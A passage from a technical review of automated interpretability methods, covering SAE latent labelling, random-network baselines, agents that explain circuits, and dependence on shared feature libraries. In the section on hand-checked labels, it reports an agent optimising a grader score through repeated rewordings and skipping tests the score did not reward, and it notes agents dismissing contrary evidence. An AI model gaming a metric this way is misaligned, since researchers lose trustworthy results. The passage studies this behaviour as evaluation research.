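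How much this matters depends on how the label is used. The description fits 90% of the tokens on which the latent is active, however rare the latent is, so an auditor who sees it active has decent evidence that the concept is present. But the description also fits 10% of the tokens on which the latent is inactive, which is almost exactly its share of all text, so an inactive latent is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

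Real labels usually fail less extremely. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the label is just "the word *stop*", that this word makes up one token in 10,000, and that a fifth of its uses follow "don't" or "won't". The label's precision is then 20%. Twenty random negatives of 32 tokens each would together contain a "stop" only about 5% of the time, so the test would usually miss the error.

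### Similar scores for a random network

The clearest evidence that good labels don't validate the units comes from networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

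- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

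The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random latents and graded its own labels by fuzzing.

The scores for the random networks were much closer to those for the trained network than to those for the control. Detection scores showed the same pattern, as did standard measures of SAE quality such as explained variance. The result held in follow-up tests with different dictionary sizes and ten times as much training data. The paper plots the scores as curves, which nearly coincide in many layers, and gives no single figure for the difference.

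The examples help to explain this. In one untrained network, a latent was active on the word "papers", and Llama wrote a label about the word "papers". The label is correct. A given token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers often turn it into another recognisable vector that an SAE can pick out. Heap and colleagues make a similar point with a simple model. If the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$ plus some noise, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

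$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}$$

The features $z$ are as sparse as before, and only their directions have changed. So an SAE can find sparse structure that comes from the text, even though the network has learned no computation. The team also saw signs that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

Comparing individual latents can separate the trained network from the random ones, although the average score doesn't. Latents from the random networks tended to be active on one token or a few, in late layers as well as early ones. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate labels. Almost none of the random networks' latents both responded to a wide range of tokens and had an accurate label.

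Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture things in trained networks that random networks lack, and claim only that high average scores don't establish this. They tested one family of models and mostly one labeller. Still, the result rules out the common argument that a dictionary must contain the network's features because its latents are easy to label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compares SAEs with null models, of which random networks are one kind.

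### Fifty labels checked by hand

In a project from the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They judged that 19 of the labels (38%) had failed.

| Kind of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens for a latent with a paragraph-break pattern |
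| Missed the effect on the output | 7 | A description of the input for a latent that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that needs 14 |

The failure rate includes more than factual errors, since only two labels were plainly false and three were just badly written. It also depends on the checkers' judgement. With 50 labels, its 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52%, if the first 50 latents are typical of the dictionary.

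Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It could look at weaker activations, write its own test sentences, strengthen a latent to see how the output changed, and revise its label. The agent improved some labels. For example, Delphi's label said that one latent responds to the word "on", and the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns about television. The agent's labels were also usually shorter and easier to read. But on the 27 latents that Parkhamchuk and Payne scored for every method, the agent averaged 81.6%, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Labels by human experts, who had similar tools and followed the project's own quality criteria, came last with 67.6%.

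The grader seems to have penalised careful labels. One expert wrote that a latent activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Another expert label scored below chance even though it held up in manual tests. The agent also learned to aim for the score. It once tried 45 rewordings in a row for a gain of 2%, and it rarely tested how latents affected the output, because the score didn't reward this. A simple script that tried several approaches and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent.

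Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the SAE's latents limit the scores, since many latents have no tidy description. They may be right, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the grading, so the experiment can't show whether the limit comes from the latents or from a grader that handles qualifications badly. The accurate label that scored below chance suggests it comes from the grader.

### What the remedies can reach

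Most of the proposed remedies test the label. Some also produce evidence about the unit, although the usual pipeline doesn't use it that way.

| Remedy | Evidence about the label | Evidence about the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Different grader models | Whether the score depends on one model's habits | None |
| Hard negatives | Whether the label is too broad | Latents that no description can tell apart |
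| Generated inputs | Cases the label misses or wrongly includes | Unexplained gaps, as in absorption |
| Output-based labels | Whether the label describes the latent's effect | Whether the latent affects the output at all |
| Human spot checks | Errors and poor wording | Incoherent or arbitrary latents, in a small sample |

Changing the grader is the easiest of these. EleutherAI found that Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores to the same labels, so the scores probably don't depend on the quirks of one model. But changing the grader wouldn't remove biases that most language models share. *DECODE* goes further by comparing three labellers and three kinds of score, but all three kinds use the latent's activations as the answer key.

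Hard negatives are passages that resemble the activating ones, such as other uses of "stop". EleutherAI looked for them among passages that activate neighbouring latents, which have similar directions. It treated the results as preliminary because neighbouring latents can be active together. If repeated attempts at labelling fail to separate two neighbours, the boundary between them may be arbitrary. *DECODE* therefore has experts compare pairs of similar latents before they judge any labels. A classifier trained on their judgements then extends them to the rest of the dictionary, which had 16,384 latents in the case study. The system can attribute a failure to the SAE rather than the labeller, but it does not retrain the SAE.

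In tests with generated inputs, a model uses the label to write new passages that should activate the latent. EleutherAI found that many labels led to passages that didn't, though some of these failures may have come from the model that wrote the passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that also wrote passages that should *not* activate the latent. Sentences about music videos showed that one latent responds to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general. The same method could expose absorption, since a list of words that start with S would soon include "short", which fails to activate the S latent. An ordinary labeller would probably add an exception to the label. To check whether the latent itself is a sound unit, someone would have to find the other latent that is active on "short" and compare the two.

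Output-based labels describe what a latent does to the network's predictions. EleutherAI examined a latent that was active on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern. Its direction, multiplied by the matrix that produces the network's output, favoured "her", "she" and "herself". Given these words, Llama changed its label to mention female pronouns. Detection and fuzzing can't grade such a label fairly, because they test labels only against the input. For the latent that predicts words about applications, an expert's correct label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are of this kind.

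A fairer test would change the latent's activation and check whether the predicted words become more or less likely. This is stronger evidence about the latent than any score based on inputs, because it measures an effect on the network. But it doesn't show that the latent is the right unit. Strengthening a "blue square" latent could make the network write about blue squares even if it stores colour and shape separately.

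Human spot checks can estimate how often labels fail. Agents could examine more latents, but labelling 1.5 million of them would cost about $600,000 to $2.6 million at the $0.39 to $1.70 per latent that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid.

Another option is to drop the label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes scoring a latent directly from its activating passages, for instance by asking a judge to pick out an intruder passage that doesn't belong. A latent with no coherent pattern should do badly on this test, and a cleverly worded label can't raise its score. But the "papers" latent from the untrained network would very likely pass.

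## What AI agents inherit when they explain circuits

An agent that explains a circuit has more freedom than a labeller, because it can revise its account when one of its experiments fails. But it usually starts from a list of components it didn't choose, and its tools and instructions contain further assumptions about what a component is. Like labellers, most of the agents tested in 2026 had no way to reject a component.

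### From a list of components to an account

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and tested it on six circuits that human researchers had published. The circuits came from models ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B and together had 143 components, nearly all of them attention heads. In the best-known task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

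The agent received 20 example prompts and studied one component at a time. It had three main tools. The first showed which earlier tokens a head attends to. The second, the logit lens, translated a component's output into the words it promotes. The third, activation patching, replaced a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measured how the prediction changed. In each round the agent read the latest results, proposed a few hypotheses and designed new experiments, until it was ready to write a final description. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, with 6,382 calls in total. Claude then sorted the components into groups by comparing the descriptions, without running further experiments.

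The agent inherited several assumptions. The researchers treated the published list of components as correct, so the agent could not find a head missing from the list, or discover that the real unit was part of a head or a combination of several. Its instructions required a single hypothesis that covered most of the prompts, so a head with two functions would get one description. The grouping step had to place every component in a group, even a head with no function.

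The tool manual also included instructions for interpreting results. For a patch that changed nothing, it listed two explanations: the component doesn't influence the answer, or both prompts contain the same relevant information. It didn't mention that another component might take over when the first one fails, as backup heads do in some transformers.

An agent that studies heads separately can also credit one head with the work of several. In the published IOI circuit, head 9 in layer 9 copies a name to the output, while other heads steer its attention away from the name that occurs twice. In a sample run, the agent tested this head on sentences with three people, with different verbs and with companies in place of people. It concluded that the head itself finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person as the recipient. This explanation fits what the head does on these prompts,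 but in the published account the choice of person depends on the other heads.

### Scoring against the published answer

GPT-5 graded each description by matching it to the closest published description for that circuit. A component counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the group that the human researchers had assigned it to. Because GPT-5 had to pick one of the groups, the difficulty varies a lot with how many there are. The circuit for comparing years has only two, so guessing would be right half the time, while the IOI circuit in GPT-2 has six.

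The agent did fairly well on this test, though it rarely matched the human accounts completely. A one-shot system did about as well. In that system, the same language model was given results from the same tools on 10 prompts, with randomly chosen patches, and wrote its description in a single pass. Perhaps the agent's extra experiments seldom changed the answer, or perhaps they improved the descriptions in ways the score could not detect, since GPT-5 only had to pick the closest match. Haklay and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and point out that the agent could test its hypotheses on new prompts, as it did, while the one-shot system couldn't. The results don't show which explanation is right, and a newer model might get more out of the experiments.

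An agent can also match a published explanation by remembering it or by making a sensible guess. When the team asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and explained their roles, mostly as published. Claude had given no sign of recognising the task while working on it. GPT-5, the judge, also described the circuit from memory, with some mistakes. For a different circuit, which tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published findings but sketched a similar algorithm from one example sentence.

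To find out how much the two systems relied on the evidence, the team scrambled it by degrees on the IOI task:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{randomly permuted result}$$

Both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so they can't have been working from memory alone. Below that, the noise made little difference. This could be a sign of memory, but the real attention pattern could also have remained visible through the noise. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the right name on every prompt. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the right name still gets at least 36% each time, while the larger false peak usually falls on a different word in each prompt. Anyone who compares ten prompts can still see that the head consistently attends to the right name.

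### When the agent disagrees with the paper

A published circuit may also be wrong or less tidy than its labels suggest. In Pythia-160M's version of the IOI circuit, earlier researchers had labeled head 6 in layer 2 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently find this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

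The original label is incomplete at best, though this doesn't refute it. The label described the head's role in one kind of sentence, and the head picks the previous token 42% of the time, far more often than chance. An agent that repeated the label without comment would have scored higher than one that reported what it saw.

The circuit for tracking objects in LLaMA-7B has a similar problem on a larger scale. It includes 40 heads labelled "value fetchers", which find the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 heads gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the cases, and one did so in just 2%. Another favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases, according to the logit lens. But replacing a head's output with one from another prompt seldom made the correct answer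 noticeably more likely, so there is little sign that these heads work against the correct answer. The group probably contains several kinds of head, some of which contribute in ways the label doesn't describe.

In these cases the agent improved on human work, but a benchmark based on published answers counts the improvement as an error. Suppose a paper describes 100 heads and gets 20 of them wrong. An agent that has memorised the paper scores 100%, and an agent that describes every head correctly scores 80%. Developers who choose by score will choose the first agent. If they also train agents on this score, the agents will learn to reproduce the paper's mistakes and its choice of units.

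An agent's disagreement with a paper isn't evidence that the agent is right. Haklay and colleagues give examples in which it was, but don't report how often the agent or the paper turned out to be right when the two disagreed. A better use of such a benchmark would be to retest the disputed components, as they did with the 150 passages. That takes much less work than checking everything, and human errors are most likely to be found there.

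### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's predictions. The team swaps the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and defines the distance between two heads as

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

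The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the predicted next-token probabilities change after a swap. The team averaged it over 40 examples per task.

A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. The standard measure for this is the silhouette score. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is

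$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the result for a whole circuit is the average over its heads. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Correlation with published grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
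| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The last column is the rank correlation between a run's silhouette score and its agreement with the human grouping, which was positive in four of the five tasks. The human groups always scored higher than random ones, though only just above zero for coloured objects. In three tasks the agent's best run scored higher than the human grouping. That might be an improvement, but choosing the best of many runs by the same score used to evaluate them favours lucky runs, especially in the acronym circuit, which has only eight heads.

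This is progress, because the score depends on the network's behaviour, and memorising a paper helps only if the paper's groups fit the network. But the score applies only to the groups, so replacing every description with nonsense wouldn't change it. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look interchangeable even if they do different things, because swapping them changes little.

The score also treats each attention head as a unit. Suppose one head does jobs A and B, and another does only A. Swapping them changes the output on prompts that need B, and the distance doesn't show that they share A. If several heads do a job only in combination, there is no single head to swap for another. And because the team swaps only heads on the published list, the score can't detect omissions from it. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems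 they found.

### Circuits with known parts

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of doubtful human answers by using networks whose circuits are known. Its benchmark has 84 small transformers, each of which implements a short program. One computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x", using an MLP to mark each "x" and an attention head to take the average. Earlier researchers had retrained the networks to make their weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in its assigned component. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI task because language models may have memorised it.

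The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three per component. At the end, it assigns each component one of five role tags, describes the role in words and infers what the whole network does. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

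| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Because 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, an agent could score 44% on the tags by always choosing that one. The descriptions are a better test, and the best agents got a little over half of the available points on them.

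On a sample of 17 components, the three proprietary models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran but often tested only part of the claim. When an agent failed to confirm any hypothesis in three attempts, HyVE kept the last one as a tentative explanation and used it in the account of the whole circuit. Later readers need to know which descriptions were kept without confirmation.

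An agent could sometimes score well without testing the network. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the networks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time, but intervened on only 15 of the 31 networks. In four cases it inferred the answer from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. Its descriptions of components were worse than HyVE's, but someone who read only its task summaries wouldn't have noticed a difference.

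The benchmark's main strength is that its developers trained the networks to keep each step of the program in a particular head or MLP. But this also makes heads and MLPs the right units by construction, so the scores measure how well agents describe correct units, not whether they would notice a wrong one. A benchmark could test that by merging two components, or adding one with no role, and giving credit to agents that report the problem.

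Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a natural network, Llama 3 8B, doing sums of three numbers. They gave the agents ten components from a published analysis, and some of these looked important under the logit lens but had little effect when removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly, and identified redundant ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the synthetic networks, got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it treated signs of the answer in a component as evidence that the component produced it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on results from synthetic circuits. Claude's result is encouraging because an agent that can find redundant components in a published list can help correct it.

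### One latent for each concept

Agents that work with sparse dictionaries have far more candidates to choose from. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents dictionaries of 131,072 latents each for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had to find the latent that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese, tax filing or weather forecasts. It could write texts and see which latents they activated, but it could not see the test texts or the human-chosen latent.

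The benchmark compares each latent with an "Expert" latent, taken from a public preset on Neuronpedia or selected by the benchmark's own procedure. One score, which Tan and colleagues call Activation, measures how well the latent separates texts with the concept from confusable and unrelated texts. Steering measures how much the concept appears in the model's answers when the latent's direction is added to its activations. The third score, Rank, compares how prominent the two latents are on texts with the concept:

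$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $r_f$ is the average position of the agent's latent when all latents are sorted by activation, and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is that of the Expert.

The best agents scored 92.9 at separating texts, close to the Expert's 98.9, but the best agent score for steering was 31.5, compared with the Expert's 57.8. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score among the agents, at 65.8, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 65.4. The Expert scored 85.6 overall.

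Part of the agents' deficit came from misreading test results. In one Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in three languages and then chose a latent that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a latent for clinical symptoms and found one that was strongly active on a medical history without symptoms, but it dismissed this activity as negligible in its report. At other times the agents tested well. Claude Opus 5 rejected a promising "cat" latent after finding that it was also active on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter".

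But some of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The Expert latents were selected or confirmed using the same texts that later measured activation, so the Expert's near-perfect activation score is expected. An agent can also lose points for finding a different latent that works as well. On one Portuguese run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the Expert's, at 88.8 against 85.0. But its average position was 643, against 13 for the Expert's, so its Rank score was $100 \times 26/656 \approx 4$ and its overall score was 64, against the Expert's 95.

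A low rank doesn't make a latent a worse account of how the network produces Portuguese, though prominence may matter for some purposes, and a weakly active latent could be easier to miss in an audit. The task also requires exactly one latent. If the dictionary has split Portuguese into several latents, or absorbed part of it into others, the correct answer is that no single latent represents it, but the agent can't submit that answer or get credit for it.

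### Annotating attribution graphs

Attribution graphs leave more for an agent to decide, because someone still has to merge the nodes into supernodes. This can take a researcher one or two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu give this job to GPT-5 mini in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). The model labels each latent from five examples and the words the latent promotes, then sorts the labels into groups, with the original prompt as context. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

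They tested the system on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model should first identify Texas. The system found a group of latents for the intermediate step in 97 cases and missed the relevant latents in two. In the remaining case, the pruned graph contained no latents for that step. Suppressing the groups in the network made the correct answer less likely, so they weren't just invented. Still, GPT-5 mini had access to the question, which would have been enough to identify the state to look for. Only one graph lacked the step, so the test also provides little evidence about false positives.

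On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the automatic groups scored about as well as the human ones or better. For example, when another language model had to pick a group's member out of ten latent descriptions, it succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of the 50 most influential latents and 67% of the time for human groups. This measure favours groups whose latents have similar labels. A person may group latents with different labels because they play the same part in the computation, which would lower the score. GPT-5 mini can't group them that way because it isn't given the connections between latents, or their layers and positions. Patel and colleagues report that its groups were too coarse to show the known structure of arithmetic circuits.

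They then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 pick out the ten most interesting, two of which they found worth presenting. In one, the prompt mentioned a highway that follows "the North", and latents for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork". This may be a sign of planning, since the model continued with the name of a river. Automation can direct people's attention in this way, but it also determines which graphs they see. Nobody reviewed the other 990 by hand, and a graph with misleading labels might look more interesting than one with accurate labels.

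*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the connections that Patel and colleagues leave out. The system groups the network's own MLP neurons when they respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction, and a language model then labels the groups. For a circuit that people had already divided into groups, the automatic labels predicted what drove each group about as well as human labels did (0.77 against 0.78) and predicted its effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). However, the system could choose the best of 20 labels for each group. On the Dallas question, switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 97% to 53% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22%.

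ADAG also examined a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills 28% of the time. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of another group, triggered by the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%. ADAG found both groups automatically. But a group's label can mislead even when its effect is real. Switching off a group that the system called "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful advice completely, though Arora and colleagues think this group mostly handles following instructions in general. Someone who trusted the label might have mistaken the group for a specific safety mechanism. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand, 64 for the capitals and 20 for the pills, so people still decided how finely to divide the circuit.

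Even good groups cover only what the graph contains. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* produced graphs of two circuits for state capitals with an average completeness score of 0.83 but a replacement score of 0.53, so nearly half of the influence on the output did not trace back to the prompt through the nodes the graphs kept. The paper expresses low confidence that the method extends to long reasoning or adversarial prompts.

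This matters more when an agent answers questions than when it only tidies a diagram. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of several agents that takes a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and answers it by following the connections in an attribution graph. Its test tasks include finding spurious features and eliciting hidden knowledge. An agent that follows a path back to an error node has to stop there. Researchers can test any spurious feature it finds by intervening on the network. If it finds none, one may still lie behind an error node, so the answer should include how much of the influence came from such nodes.

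## How shared feature libraries and tools can fix the choice of units

Training dictionaries for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers who build interpretability agents often download dictionaries that others have trained. A latent from a popular collection can therefore appear in many labels, benchmarks and papers, and if it is a bad unit, they all share the fault. People and agents may also keep using a library after they know of a better option, a problem known as lock-in.

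### The shared stock

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* for its Gemma 3 models, with SAEs for three places in every layer and transcoders for every layer (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba followed in 2026 with *Qwen-Scope*, a suite for its own models that the Qwen Team (2026) presents as a tool for building models as well as studying them.

Many people access such dictionaries through Neuronpedia, which adds labels, examples and an API. The same organisation maintains SAELens, a code library for training and loading SAEs. In the model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google tells users to load the dictionaries with SAELens.

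| Resource | Contents | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | SAEs and transcoders, mostly with about 16,000 to 1 million latents each | Ten versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Qwen-Scope | 544 SAEs with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents each | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Neuronpedia | Over 5 terabytes of activations, labels and other data | 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
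| circuit-tracer | Code for attribution graphs | Any model in the Transformers library, given transcoders and a short mapping |

Neuronpedia advertises a search over 50 million latents and other vectors. That figure looks out of date, since *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million latents for Gemma 3 alone. The site also lists SAEBench, the benchmark for comparing SAEs, among its releases.

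### Four routes to lock-in

Shared feature libraries can fix the choice of units partly because they are expensive to replace. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to make Gemma Scope 2, according to a statement in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. A replacement would also need labels. Labelling 64 million latents would cost about $55,000 at the price EleutherAI estimated for GPT-2, or about $25 million at the lowest price Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent.

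Old labels tend to stay in place. On Neuronpedia, one GPT-2 latent still had a description by GPT-3.5 next to a later one by GPT-4o-mini. Another Neuronpedia page describes a Llama latent as active on the word "clean" and its variants, "indicating a focus on cleanliness and organization". The second half is the labeller's speculation, but an agent that retrieves the label receives that too.

Benchmarks can also fix the units. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, agents must submit one latent from a given dictionary, so an agent with a better unit from elsewhere could not enter it. The Qwen Team uses latents to judge benchmarks themselves. It records the set $F(x_i)$ of latents active on the last token of each test question and combines these sets into a fingerprint of the whole benchmark:

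$$F(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)$$

If further questions add few new latents, the team considers the benchmark redundant. Trimming it could save a lot of computing, and some questions are near duplicates, such as two that ask what percentage of some spools are blue and what percentage of some socks are red. But the dictionary might have one latent for percentages even if the network computes shares and percentage changes differently. A developer who trimmed the benchmark by this measure might then drop one of these kinds of question and stop testing that skill. To catch this, developers can check whether the shorter benchmark ranks models in the same order as the full one.

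The Qwen Team also uses latents in training. To stop a model from unexpectedly switching to another language, the team penalizes that language's latents during fine-tuning. If these latents turn out to be poor units, a new dictionary will not undo their effect on the model's weights.

Tools restrict the choice more directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Neuronpedia added Qwen-Scope dictionaries for one middle layer in each of three models. Together these have about 180,000 latents, or half a percent of the Qwen-Scope release. According to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page, the site had not enabled the function that runs new text through the model. An agent limited to this page could read stored examples but could not test a label on a new sentence or check whether another layer had a better candidate.

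Recommended settings matter too, because busy researchers and agents will often accept them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of 262,000 latents with an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people interested in a model's behaviour. *Sparse but Wrong* found signs of mixed latents in Gemma-2-2b once L0 fell below about 200. That threshold may not apply to the newer suite, which covers a different family of models and uses a training method that should reduce absorption, but the finding is a reason to check the default. Google DeepMind suggests that users consider 16,000 latents for circuits to reduce computation, although wider dictionaries give a richer analysis. The smaller dictionaries could make hedging worse in circuit work, which depends most on the units.

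The last way the choice of units could become fixed is through published papers, and this has the weakest evidence. Claude could recite the published IOI circuit from memory, so language models do learn particular explanations from papers. They plausibly also learn to expect explanations to consist of latents or attention heads, but that is conjecture. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, suspect that automated research agents are especially unlikely to try ideas from other sciences. This is an impression, prompted by a physical scientist who had applied a method from systems biology to attribution graphs. His tool loads graphs in Neuronpedia's format, so even this new idea used existing units.

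### From a released dictionary to a published percentage

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an agent, DAFI, to draw a general finding from the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google DeepMind had trained and published. DAFI took latents from the dictionaries and gathered evidence on what activates each one and how the output changes under an intervention. It used this evidence to describe the input, the output and how the two are connected, and it revised each part in response to feedback.

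Describing both input and output is an improvement, because many ordinary labels describe only the input. The team reports gains of 13.1 percentage points on its input score and 38.9 on its output score, each over a different earlier method. It then compared the input and output sides of each latent and found that 70.7% of the latents with reliable descriptions respond to one thing and promote another.

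This percentage counts entries in a dictionary, so it depends on the dictionary as well as on Gemma. Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents, and 70 of them respond to one thing and promote another. If a wider dictionary splits each of the other 30 in two and leaves the 70 alone, the share falls to $70/130 \approx 54\%$, although the network hasn't changed. The count also leaves out latents without reliable descriptions, and some of those may be the worst units.

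The finding may still hold for Gemma in some form. A network has to turn what it reads into what it writes, so it would be odd if the two always matched. Running DAFI on dictionaries with other widths and random seeds would show how much the figure depends on this particular dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its settings, so researchers could do part of this without training new dictionaries.

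### What would show lock-in

All of this shows that people depend on shared libraries and tools. Google's instructions point to one loading library, at least one benchmark takes reference answers from Neuronpedia, and agents label latents that other people trained. But people may depend on a library because it is the best one available, and sharing it saves a lot of duplicated work.

Papers that still use the first Gemma Scope are weak evidence of lock-in. Its successor covers only Gemma 3, and Google keeps the original available for people who study Gemma 2, according to its *Gemma Scope* documentation. Researchers who want to compare a new method with an old one also have good reason to use the same dictionary for both.

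Llama 3.1 8B would be a better test, because several groups have published dictionaries for it. Researchers could find which dictionary works best for some task, publish the result, and a year later count how many new papers and automated requests still use the others. Neuronpedia could help by publishing how often people and agents request each dictionary. There would be lock-in if agents kept choosing a worse dictionary because it came first in a list or had more labels.

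McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents. Without one, it is harder to prove that the field is locked into units worse than the alternatives. Lock-in is probably also more likely, since nobody can show by measurement that switching is worth the trouble.

### Groups that have already moved

The best evidence against lock-in is that some of the main suppliers have changed direction. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved effort away from SAEs after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests. It then set out a "pragmatic" programme, in which researchers start from practical problems and judge methods by how much they help. In their paper on Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues say they are "less excited" about research into new SAE designs and more interested in uses such as debugging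 strange behaviour. Their open problems include finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

Yet the same team released a more comprehensive suite than before, explaining that outsiders had done good research with the first one and might do so again. That seems a more natural explanation than lock-in, even though the team kept releasing suites after its own enthusiasm had faded. It had made basic SAE research a lower priority but had not concluded that dictionaries are useless.

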